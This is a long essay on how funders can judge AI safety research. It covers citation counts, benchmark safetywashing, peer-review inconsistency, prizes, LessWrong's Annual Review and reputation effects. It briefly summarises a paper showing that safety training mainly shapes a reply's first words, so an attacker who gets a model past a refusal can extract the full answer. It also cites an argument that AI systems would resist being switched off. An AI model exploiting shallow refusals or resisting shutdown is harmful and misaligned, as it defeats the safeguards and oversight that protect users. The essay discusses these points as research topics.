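These small numbers probably understate the amount of work on scheming, because the count leaves out workshop papers, preprints that no conference accepted, company reports and forum posts, where much safety research appears. It also leaves out papers that reviewers rejected, and reviewers are not very consistent. Each paper gets a single topic, so an interpretability paper about deception may count only as interpretability. Only about 600 of the papers have a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or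 funder. The rest come mostly from the wider machine learning community, which also writes many of the citations.

A broader definition of AI safety research includes far more papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts 11,829 AI safety articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024. It puts them at 21% of the world total, which implies a total of about 56,000. The three conferences accepted 585 safety papers in those years. Two people who look up the average citations of a safety paper could therefore be using sets that differ in size by a factor of almost 100.

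Which papers rank highest also depends on what counts as safety work. Dan Hendrycks published two papers in 2019 on making image classifiers more robust, and researchers argued over whether either belonged on a list of safety work. At the time of that argument, one had about four times as many citations as the other. If the more cited paper belonged, it led that year's list by a wide margin.

### Citations go mostly to a few companies

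Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They split the credit for each paper according to where its authors worked, so an organisation with two of a paper's four authors got half of its citations. Here are three of the companies and the two universities with the most papers:

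| Organisation | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |

These figures cover all generative AI research. Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability work, and the companies' lead is even greater among those. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities.

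The data omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models with RLHF, which had about 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three quarters, to about 30,700. That one paper has two thirds as many citations as Stanford's 828 papers combined. When citations are this concentrated in a few papers, an organisation's average mostly depends on whether it wrote one of them.

The companies may do better safety research because they have newer models and bigger computing budgets. But they also choose what to release, and a company that publishes 64 papers in five years may be publishing only its strongest. Their papers describe products that millions of people use, so anyone who writes about those products has a reason to cite them. Citation data can't distinguish between these explanations.

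The gap also depends on which companies are included and how safety research is defined. In ETO's broader count, safety articles average 100 citations at Microsoft, 90 at Carnegie Mellon and 45 at IBM. A funder who assumed that industry papers get more citations would overrate IBM.

### When the citations come from capabilities research

Many more people work on making AI useful than on making it safe, so a safety paper can become very highly cited only if the larger group finds a use for it. For example, anyone who trains a chatbot with RLHF, or compares a new training method with it, has a reason to cite OpenAI's RLHF paper, whether or not they care about safety. A paper on how to contain a model that is trying to escape has no such audience, and could never pass a hundred citations even if it were just as important to the few people who need it.

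Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, can gather citations almost automatically, because companies and universities cite a benchmark each time they report a new model's score on it. If the benchmark's description includes the word "safety", those citations look like evidence of safety research.

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined what AI safety benchmarks measure. The researchers gave dozens of language models a range of ordinary ability tests, combined each model's results into one capability score, and checked how strongly those scores correlated with results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was strong for many benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore improve on TruthfulQA just by building a more capable model. But scores for social bias had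 little to do with capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

A safety property can matter even when scores on it closely match models' general ability. People are better off with models that don't repeat falsehoods, whatever the cause. But if ordinary progress would have brought the improvement, a safety team that worked on it made less difference than the rising scores suggest. Funders should check whether models of equal ability get different scores on a well-cited safety benchmark. If they don't, the benchmark's citations mostly reflect the release of new models.

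### How to read a citation count

Suppose a 2022 paper introduced a method that uses a language model's internal activity to detect false statements, and the paper now has 400 citations. A funder wants to know what that number means. All figures for this paper are invented.

A paper's citation count is best compared with those of papers of the same age and topic. *A two-stage model for factors influencing citation counts* (Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz, 2025) notes that papers in fast-growing fields tend to get more citations, because many new papers cite a small earlier literature. AI safety is an extreme example. For each safety paper that the three conferences accepted in 2022, they accepted 46 more between 2023 and 2026, compared with eight for machine learning as a whole. For each safety paper from 2024, there have been fewer than five later ones, so a 2024 paper with 100 citations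 may have done better than a 2022 paper with 400.

If the average machine learning paper from 2022 has 80 citations and the average safety paper has 200, this paper's 400 citations are five times the first average but only twice the second. The comparison with safety papers is fairer, but there were only 48 of them that year, so a single paper with 5,000 citations would raise the average by more than 100. This paper's rank among them is more reliable, and ninth out of 48 is good but not remarkable.

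Then remove the authors' citations of their own work. If there are 40, that leaves 360. Draw 60 of those at random, because the first page of a search engine's results will favour well-known papers, and read the passages that mention the method. Sort them by use:

| How the citing paper uses the method | In the sample | Scaled up to 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions it in passing | 33 | 198 |
| Uses it to make models more capable or useful | 12 | 72 |
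| Builds on it in safety research | 9 | 54 |
| Tests or disputes it | 3 | 18 |
| Describes it wrongly | 3 | 18 |

The best estimate is that 54 safety papers built on the method, but with a sample of 60 the true number could easily be anywhere from 30 to 90. If a paper on a less popular topic has only 60 citations, the funder can read them all and might find that 30 are from safety papers that build on it. The first paper would then have almost seven times the citations but less than twice the estimated use in safety, and their actual use in safety could well be equal.

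The three papers that test the method deserve the most attention. If the method failed in two of them, the 54 papers that built on it may be worth very little. The 72 capabilities papers need to be judged separately because they could count for or against the method.

At ten minutes each, the sample takes ten hours, which is worth spending on a $5 million grant but not on a $20,000 one. A language model can do the first sort, with a person checking some of its answers. Both will miss some influential citations, because authors don't always write down what influenced them. Teplitskiy and colleagues warn that outside readers tend to mistake these citations for empty ones. The funder can email ten of the citing authors and ask the question from that survey, how much the reference influenced the research choices in their paper. It is also worth asking what they would have done without it.

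Finally, a reader can search sources that citation indexes don't cover, including LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, government guidance, and public code. If two companies' reports describe using the method to test a model before release, those reports may add nothing to the count of 400. But if either test changed what the company did, it could matter more than all 54 papers.

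## What prizes and votes select

Prize judges can read a paper and think about it, which a citation count doesn't require. Anyone who relies on an award needs to know whether judges pick the work that mattered, and whether the award itself affects the winner's later success. If it does, that success is poor evidence that the judges chose well.

### How often judges agree

NeurIPS, one of the three leading machine learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees to see whether they would accept the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as the conference's chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they had only 22 in common. If they had chosen at random, they would have shared about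 11.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. After correcting for some reviewers being harsher than others, they estimated that half of the variation in scores reflected something all reviewers could see in a paper and the other half individual reviewers' opinions.

By the second test, in 2021, the conference had grown more than fivefold, but the results were similar. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some disagreements were close calls, in which one committee rejected a paper, the other gave it an ordinary acceptance, and at least one had marked its decision as one that could go the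 other way. Counting these as agreements lowers the disagreement rate to 16%.

The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other recommended 25, with only three in common. Of the 51 papers that at least one committee wanted to highlight, the other committee rejected 26. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that agreement on which papers to highlight was only 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for ordinary acceptances.

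This is a bad sign for prizes, because they are more selective than spotlights. But a prize committee usually reads a short list closely, which neither experiment tested. The committees also considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience, which is a matter of taste.

More careful judges might still disagree, because there may be no single correct ranking. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, the co-authors disagreed about a third of the time, although they knew the work better than any reviewer. One person may care most about rigour and another about new ideas. A funder who learns that a paper won an award should therefore ask which qualities the judges valued.

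### Whether the winners get cited more

Researchers have mostly tested judges' choices against later citations. Citations are a flawed standard, for the reasons in the previous section, but they are available for thousands of papers.

Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the review scores of the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014 and their citations seven years later (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The correlation was weak (0.22) among the rejected papers they could trace. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which probably explains part of the difference between the two correlations, because a correlation shrinks when scores vary less.

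Grant panels seem to do better. *Big names or big ideas*, a study of more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), found that a panel score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Better scores were still associated with better results after the researchers accounted for applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the panels weren't just rewarding reputation. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, an annotated version of the study, explains that the study covers only funded grants because funding affects what a scientist produces. The study therefore can't show how the rejected projects would have done if they had been funded.

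Best-paper awards also predict citations better than chance. In *Peer-Selected "Best Papers"*, Wainer, Eckmann and Rocha (2015) studied 29 computer science conferences whose judges chose the winners before publication. A best paper had a 72% chance of getting more citations than a random paper from the same conference and year according to one database, and a 78% chance according to another. Just over half of the winners were in the top tenth by citations.

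To check whether the judges had simply picked well-known research groups, Wainer and colleagues compared winners with other papers by the same authors at the same conference. The winners still had more citations 74% of the time. They also doubted that the award had caused the extra citations, because the winners' advantage didn't fade over the years and many conference websites don't say which papers won. But the advantage also wouldn't fade if the award boosted citations permanently, and authors list awards on their own web pages.

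Picking the single best paper is harder than picking a good one. *Peer review versus citations* (Coupé, 2013) examined economics and finance journals' prizes for the best article of the year. The winner was rarely the most cited article (about a quarter of the time, according to Wainer and colleagues). It usually had more citations than the median article, but it had more than the runners-up in only a small majority of cases. So a funder can reasonably treat a best-paper award as a sign that a paper is above average, but should give almost no weight to the difference between first and second place.

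Authors may be better judges of their own work than reviewers are. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked people who had submitted several papers to ICML 2023 to rank their submissions. Over the following 16 months, the papers that authors ranked first received an average of 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last. Papers with higher review scores also received more citations, but the differences were not statistically significant. Reviewers gave the most cited paper in the study, with 979 citations, a lower score than its authors' other submissions, although its authors had ranked it first.

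Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, seven had been rejected by the conference, and 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors. The second figure is only limited evidence of authors' judgment, because an author with two papers has to rank one of them first, and 14 of the 22 also had the highest review score among their author's submissions. Authors may also promote the paper they like best, which could raise its citations. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for self-citations and for when authors posted a preprint, but they couldn't account for promotion through talks and private emails. Still, a funder can easily ask applicants to rank their own past papers, and a ranking prevents applicants from simply calling all of them excellent.

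### Judging after ten years

Many conferences also give "test of time" awards, usually to papers about ten years old. By then, judges can see how other people have used the work. *CausalCite* (Kumar, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compared both kinds of award with its own measure of influence. The measure matches each later paper that cites a given work with up to ten papers from the same year that cover very similar subjects but don't build on that work. It then subtracts the matched papers' average citations (on a logarithmic scale) from those of the citing paper, and adds up these differences to score the original work.

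The score correlated at 0.64 with test-of-time awards at ten leading AI conferences, but at only 0.35 with best-paper awards. Kumar and colleagues suggest that best-paper judges have a harder task because they must forecast a paper's influence, while test-of-time judges only have to look back. But test-of-time judges can also see plain citation counts, which correlated at 0.49 with their awards. Some of the agreement may therefore come from judges and researchers using the same data.

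Kumar and colleagues describe their measure as an estimate of what would have happened if a paper had never been published. The measure leaves out replaceability, so it doesn't estimate counterfactual value as this report uses the term. If two teams published the same method a month apart, both versions could get a high score, because papers building on either one could do better than similar papers that used neither.

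Prizes outside computer science also tend to go to highly cited papers. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found, as its authors expected, that highly cited papers are more likely to win major awards. A funder who sees a paper with both a prize and 5,000 citations shouldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

### Too few places, and prizes that come late

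The Nobel committees may divide a science prize among at most three people. In the 1940s and 1950s, Alfred Blalock and Helen Taussig received more than 50 nominations for developing an operation for babies born with a serious heart defect. Scientists also nominated many other heart surgeons. According to *Who is who in cardiovascular research?*, the committee could not agree on which one, two or three were the most important, and none of them won. A smaller field with one obvious leader would not have had this problem.

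The limit is harder to defend in modern science. Scientific American points out that discovering the Higgs boson took about 6,000 researchers, and that the Nobel Foundation's statutes allow the science committees to honour an organisation, as the peace prize committee often does. Casadevall and Fang (2013) argue in *Is the Nobel Prize good for science?* that the prize distorts the history of science by presenting shared discoveries as the work of individuals. The prizes also cluster heavily in a few fields, so a scientist's chance of winning depends partly on their choice of field.

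The mathematicians who award the Fields Medal acknowledged at their 1994 congress that past medallists were only a selection from a much larger group whose impact was at least as great (quoted in Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2020, *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*). This is another example of Merton's forty-first chair, and the same problem would apply to a safety technique that a dozen groups improved in small steps.

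Prizes can also come too late to guide funding decisions. The biochemist Katalin Karikó spent years at the University of Pennsylvania working on messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making proteins. The university demoted her in 1995 because, according to Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel* (2023), her bosses thought the work was unproductive. She and her colleague Drew Weissman struggled to get funding. Their key paper showed that altering some of RNA's chemical building blocks reduces the immune system's reaction to it. *Nature* rejected the paper without sending it to reviewers, and a less well-known journal published it in 2005.

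The Nobel Assembly (2023) gave them the prize in medicine, calling their discoveries critical to the development of mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. By then it was clear from the vaccines that the work mattered. A rival vaccine's results are better evidence of how much difference the work made. The German company CureVac used unaltered RNA, and its vaccine was about 48% effective in its main trial, compared with about 95% for the one from Pfizer and BioNTech. The two results aren't directly comparable, because CureVac used a smaller dose and tested its vaccine later, against newer variants.

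Universities also demote scientists whose research does lead nowhere, and hardly anyone writes articles about them, so one neglected laureate doesn't show that funders usually pass over the best work.

### What happens to a topic after a prize

Jin and colleagues studied how a whole research topic changes after a scientist who works on it wins a prize. They linked 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had no prize but had grown in the same way over the ten years before the prize. They matched on six measures, including the numbers of papers, citations, new researchers and highly cited scientists.

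Before the prize, the prizewinning and matched topics were statistically indistinguishable. A gap opened the year after, and ten years later the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers a year and receiving 33% more citations than the matched topics. They also had 37% more new entrants and 47% more star scientists (those in the most cited 5% of their discipline). These are averages, and about 40% of prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches.

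A topic's growth after it wins a prize can't confirm that the judges chose well, because the prize itself may have caused some of that growth. Suppose a committee tosses a coin to choose between two topics, each of which would produce 1,000 papers a year in ten years' time without a prize. If the prize adds 40%, the winner will produce 1,400, and the committee will seem to have had remarkable foresight whichever topic won.

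Another possibility is that the prize has no effect and the judges can foresee which topics will grow. Jin and colleagues could match topics only on things they could count, but a committee may also know that a new instrument has just started working, or that someone has solved a problem that had held everybody up. That knowledge could lead it to pick a topic that was about to grow anyway, even though the topic's earlier numbers looked like those of its matches. Growth was greater after prizes for recent research, which fits either explanation. Jin and colleagues therefore describe the link as a statistical association and don't claim that prizes cause growth.

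They did check one alternative explanation, that prizewinning topics got more money. For the 2,853 topics with NIH funding, the amount was about the same before and after the prize, and no higher than for matched topics. This doesn't rule out extra money from companies, universities or private donors.

The results are harder to interpret because each prize was linked to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, about four topics per award. Judges were probably not honouring the winner's work on many of these topics. If those topics grew anyway, people may have been following the winner rather than the discovery.

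Even if prizes cause growth, not all of that growth is a net gain. About half of the new entrants were publishing their first paper, and the rest came from other topics, which presumably lost some of those researchers' time. A safety prize that attracts people from capabilities research has a very different effect from one that moves them between two safety topics of equal value.

Outcomes that publicity can't easily change, such as whether a paper's results replicate, are a better test of whether judges chose well than the paper's readership, which a prize may increase.

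### Contests and awards for safety work

AI safety researchers have set up prizes of their own. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, two writers on LessWrong, started the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017 with $5,000 from Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF. They asked for new ideas about alignment, first published online during the contest. They liked the entries enough to raise the first round's prize money to $15,000, and ran further rounds until the end of 2018.

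Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute won the top prize in the first round for classifying the ways a measure can stop being useful once people aim for it. This looks like a good choice, since he and David Manheim developed the classification into a paper that researchers still use. A later prize went to a 67-page paper that was already under way when its round began, which started an argument about whether a prize should reward only work that it caused.

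The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano later founded, ran a more specific contest in 2022. It asked for ways to make an AI system report what it has learned even when people can't check the answer. Contestants proposed methods, and the judges looked for situations in which each method would fail. The centre received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, although nobody solved the problem. Judges with a test like this should agree more often than judges deciding whether a paper is "good", but the contest can still pose the wrong problem.

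The Inverse Scaling Prize, which also began in 2022, paid for examples of tasks that language models do worse on as they get larger. The judges chose eleven. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried these tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing power as those in the contest. Only four still showed a steady decline, while on six others performance fell and then improved again in the largest models. The judges hadn't misread the evidence they had, but within months it was clear that the prize didn't prove a lasting weakness in large models.

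The main machine learning conferences now also give awards to some safety papers. In 2025, one of ICLR's three outstanding paper awards went to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. They showed that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer, so an attacker who gets the model to start answering instead of refusing can often get the full answer. That year ICML gave an award to a position paper arguing that AI safety should prioritise the future of work, a topic that many safety researchers would not count as part of their field.

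It is too early to say whether these papers mattered. NeurIPS usually gives its test-of-time award to papers that are ten years old, so Christiano and colleagues' 2017 NeurIPS paper on training AI systems with human preferences should become eligible in 2027. Waiting ten years makes for better judgement, but the award comes too late for a funder who expects the critical decisions about AI to be made before then.

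### The LessWrong Annual Review

In LessWrong's Annual Review, users vote on which posts made the most important intellectual contributions. They vote about a year after the posts are published, when the first excitement has worn off. The review covers everything on the site, including philosophy and book reviews, so its ranking is not specific to safety research.

Users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them. A nominated post then needed at least one written review and a positive total from the first round of voting to reach the final vote. The site selected 50 of the 196 posts that qualified, about 1% of all the posts written that year.

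Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 takes one point, strength 4 takes ten, and strength 9 takes 45, so a voter can give the strongest vote to only eleven posts. The limit makes voters decide which posts they care about most. It also gives more influence to people with time to read widely, because someone who has read only a few posts will struggle to use all their points.

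The delay helps because, after a year, voters know whether they have used an idea or forgotten it, and they may have seen others test it. A post that was popular at first but did badly in the review was probably a fad. But a year isn't long enough to find out whether most safety research worked. People can also only nominate posts they remember, so the review is unlikely to pick out a good post that hardly anyone read. Nobody nominated 86% of the posts from 2024, so the review provides no evidence about their quality.

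The site also multiplies each vote by a number that rises with the voter's karma, the points that users earn when others vote for what they write. Experienced users may well be better judges, but they gained their karma by writing things the same community liked, so the weighting favours work that fits its existing tastes. An outsider with strong evidence that a popular approach doesn't work would have very little influence on the result.

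The number of voters is also small. For the 2024 posts, 363 people voted, and only 135 cast six or more votes. With 196 posts to choose from, the difference between 45th and 55th place could easily depend on a few voters with high multipliers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote six of the top 50, including the winner. He may have written six of the best posts, or voters may have been more likely to read a post with his name on it, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

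The written reviews are more useful to a funder than the ranking because they can give direct evidence of what a post did. The site encourages reviewers to give details, for example that they sent a post to seven people and it helped them understand something, or that it changed their plans. In the 2024 review, 94 people wrote reviews.

Reviews also record disagreements that a vote total doesn't show. A post on AI control was among the leaders in the previous year's review, and the site displays a critical reply by the researcher John Wentworth alongside it. But a post needs one review to qualify, and a negative review counts, so someone who thinks an unreviewed post is bad may do better not to review it.

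Like other prizes, the review affects how much attention the winners get later. The site displays them in a permanent "Best of LessWrong" collection, where new readers find them. If researchers are still discussing those posts in five years, the display will be part of the reason.

### Rewarding people who prevented harm

The Future of Life Award comes closest to rewarding counterfactual value. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, gives the $50,000 prize to people who made the world much better than it might have been and received little recognition for it at the time.

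The first award, in 2017, went to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships were dropping small explosives to force his submarine to the surface. By most accounts, the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and Arkhipov refused to agree. Hardly anyone else could have stopped the launch, so he was almost irreplaceable. He had no publications to cite, and he died in 1998.

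The 2021 award is a less clear case. One winner, Joseph Farman, led the British team that reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The finding helped bring about a treaty against the chemicals responsible. But NASA's satellites had been recording the same losses, and its scientists published a confirmation the following year. If they would have noticed the hole without Farman, his team may have sped up the discovery by only a year or two. That could still have been worth a great deal, because governments signed the treaty in 1987, just two years after his team's report.

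The institute doesn't apply its rule about recognition strictly. In 2022 it honoured eight people for work on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause famine. They included Carl Sagan, one of the most famous scientists of the twentieth century, and Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for other work.

In 2024 the award went to three people for early work on the ethics and safety of computing. One was Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off. The judges knew when they chose Arkhipov that there had been no nuclear war in 1962, but they had to guess about Omohundro, because nobody yet knows whether his warning will help prevent anything.

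## How reputation feeds on itself

Suppose two equally good papers have one citation each, and each paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to how many it already has. The first new citation is equally likely to go to either paper. The paper that gets it then has two citations to the other's one, so it has a two-in-three chance of getting the next.

After three new citations, paper A is equally likely to have gained none, one, two or three of them. Its chance of gaining all three is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. It can gain exactly two in three orders, each with a probability of 1/12, for a total of 1/4. After n new citations, every possible split has a probability of 1/(n + 1). In the long run, A's share of the citations is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. Half the time, one paper ends up with at least three times as many citations as the other,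 and one time in ten it ends up with at least nineteen times as many.

Most of this comes from early luck. The paper that gets the first new citation finishes ahead three times out of four. If ten readers had cited each paper on its merits before anyone began to follow the counts, the chance of a threefold gap would be about 2% instead of 50%.

Heesen (2016), in *Academic superstars*, describes larger models of this kind, in which new papers keep arriving and cite older ones in proportion to the citations they already have. The number of papers with n citations then falls roughly as 1/n³, which is close to the real pattern. This doesn't prove that citations are mostly luck, because Heesen's own model gives a similarly unequal pattern when academics prefer to read more valuable papers. In that model, small differences in value lead to very large differences in readership. To separate luck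 from merit, researchers need to compare how people treat the same work, or equally good work, under different conditions.

### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used that group's downloads as their measure of quality. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Each world's counts started at zero.

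Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently. The same song did much better in some worlds than in others. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid, and success became more unequal and harder to predict.

Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (Watts, 2007) describes a song that ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for downloads, compared with about 10% if the order had been random. Popularity was therefore evidence of quality, but a poor way to rank two decent songs.

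Research differs from pop music because a method can fail, and people who build on it may notice. That should limit how much luck can help a bad paper. But Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets than in their experiment, because their participants couldn't talk to each other and saw no advertising or press coverage.

### What a famous name adds

Researchers can study how reputation affects citations by pairing similar papers and seeing what happens when one author's standing changes. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, studied appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research. An appointment is a major honour, but the big budget it brings could also improve the scientist's later work, so they counted citations only to papers published before the appointment. They matched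 3,636 of these papers with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same fields. Both papers in each pair appeared in the same journal in the same year and had almost identical citation records up to the appointment.

Across all the pairs, the appointment made little difference. The clear exception was papers published the year before it. Over the next ten years, they received 24 more citations than the matched papers, which averaged 68. This 35% increase was enough to move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. The gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals, and larger for papers on newer topics and for scientists who were less eminent when they were appointed. Readers seem to have relied on the appointment when they had little other information.

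All the scientists in this comparison were already distinguished, so the study measures what happens when a well-known scientist becomes better known. An obscure scientist may gain more from recognition. *The golden leap* (Doleac, Hengel and Mohnen, 2025) found that around the time economists first publish in one of their field's top five journals, their earlier papers attract more citations. When a man and a woman wrote that first top-five paper together, the woman's earlier work gained much more than the man's.

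A name can have a much larger effect when someone is deciding whether a paper deserves publication. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent the same finance paper to hundreds of reviewers. One of its two authors was Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations. The other was Sabiou Inoua, a junior researcher at the same university with 42. In the cleanest comparison, 313 reviewers agreed to read the paper before they saw any name. The manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither:

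| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although every version had the same data and conclusions.

Huber and colleagues also tried naming the author in the invitation. Of those who replied, 39% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith and 29% when it named Inoua. The reviewers who accepted Inoua's version were milder than average, and his results no longer differed significantly, in the statistical sense, from the anonymous paper's, while Smith kept most of his advantage.

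This was one paper with one pair of authors, and few researchers are as famous as Smith. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts on a scale from 4 to 20. Changing an author's university or country made almost no difference to the ratings, probably less than 0.3 points on average. The raters had nothing at stake, though, and a university is weaker evidence about an author than the author's own record. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments on this question are few and can reach incompatible conclusions.

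### What an early grant adds

Grants allow a near-miss comparison, which compares people just above a funding threshold with people just below it. The two groups should be almost equally good, so later differences between them probably come from the grant. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, did this for a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs €250,000. Here are the applicants closest to the threshold:

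| Later outcome | Just won the early grant | Just missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Was a full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

The early grant helped its narrow winners get more funding later. Within eight years, they had received more than twice as much from other grants as the people who had narrowly missed, a difference of about €180,000. But Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the threshold.

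Part of the gap of 16 percentage points arose because the losers stopped applying. If they had applied as often as the winners, the gap would have been a third to a half smaller, depending on how well the extra applicants did. But among those who did apply, 44% of the early winners succeeded, compared with 25% of the others. Reviewers may have favoured people who already had a grant, or the grant may have given its winners time to write better proposals.

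*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a much larger replication led by Vincent Traag, found a smaller effect across 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Canada and Europe. Overall, 26% of people who won early-career funding later won more funding, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants near the funding threshold, the figures were 20% and 18%. The researchers put this gap at about three percentage points using unrounded figures, with roughly a 9% chance that the early grant didn't help at all. Most of the overall difference therefore came from existing differences between winners and other applicants rather than from the grant itself.

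The replication also points to applicants' behaviour rather than kinder reviewers. In a model of all the applicants, including those far from the threshold, an average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning and 29% after losing. Early winners' later proposals did not get better review scores, and may have got slightly worse ones.

Most of these programmes had no strict cut-off, so the researchers had to estimate the threshold, which makes the comparison less clean than the Dutch one. They also couldn't follow people who applied to a different funder, so the true effect is even smaller if rejected applicants were more likely to do that. The Dutch effect may be larger because young scientists there depended so heavily on one programme. For funders elsewhere, the effect is probably closer to three percentage points than sixteen.

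The replication also explains a result that had seemed to show that failure helps. Among people near the threshold who applied again, those who had lost the first time had higher citation impact between the two applications. But if losers return mainly when their research is going well, the comparison leaves out those who did badly and gave up. When the researchers included all the original applicants, the difference disappeared. A funder who checks on rejected applicants by looking up only those still working in the field will make the same mistake.

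According to these studies, status has a large effect when a judge sees a very famous name on unpublished work, a modest effect when readers cite recent papers by someone newly honoured, and little or no effect for papers that the field has had several years to assess. In funding, status works mainly by keeping winners in the competition. Small advantages can still add up over a career. Someone who is 10% more likely than an equally good colleague to pass each of five stages is about 60% more likely to pass all of them.

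### When a reputation is good evidence

Some of this favouritism may be reasonable. Strevens (2006), in *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science*, argues that the effect allocates credit fairly, although scientists regard it as a fault. As Heesen explains the argument, a successful scientist's name on a paper makes the result more believable, and the scientist earns extra credit for that. Readers can't check every measurement, so it makes sense to trust someone whose earlier results held up.

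Heesen objects that a record of success may be due to luck. In an invented example, good researchers succeed in 80% of their projects and average ones in 50%. The chance of five successes in a row is then 33% for a good researcher and 3% for an average one. If one researcher in ten is good, 54% of those with five straight successes are good. If only one in a hundred is good, the figure is under 10%, and the rest are average researchers who were lucky.

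I don't think this defeats Strevens's argument. In the second case, a perfect record still raises the chance that a researcher is good from 1% to almost 10%, which is enough reason for a funder to read that person's next proposal before others, but not to approve it unread.

Heesen also claims that nobody can find out whether most stars are competent. In his view, the only measure of a paper's value is what other academics think of it, and they rate famous people's work more highly. But reviewers can read papers without names on them, and other teams can rerun experiments. If well-known researchers' work also does better in those tests, their reputation is evidence of competence.

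The experiment with Smith's paper suggests that reviewers react to an author's name more strongly than the information justifies. Few authors are Nobel laureates, so a reviewer with an anonymous manuscript should already assume that somebody less famous wrote it. Seeing Inoua's name should change that reviewer's opinion very little, yet rejections rose from 48% to 65%. Inoua was at the start of his career, which is slightly more informative than not being famous, but that hardly seems to justify such a large change among reviewers who could read the whole paper.

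Strevens's defence is strongest when the reader can't check the work and the author earned the reputation through results that other people tested. It is weaker when the reputation came from a popular book or a famous employer, or when the new work is of a different kind. A brilliant mathematician's name is good evidence that a proof is correct, but much weaker evidence that a proposal for testing language models will work. Reputation is also less useful for judging past work, because once other people have tried a method, their results are better evidence than the inventor's name.

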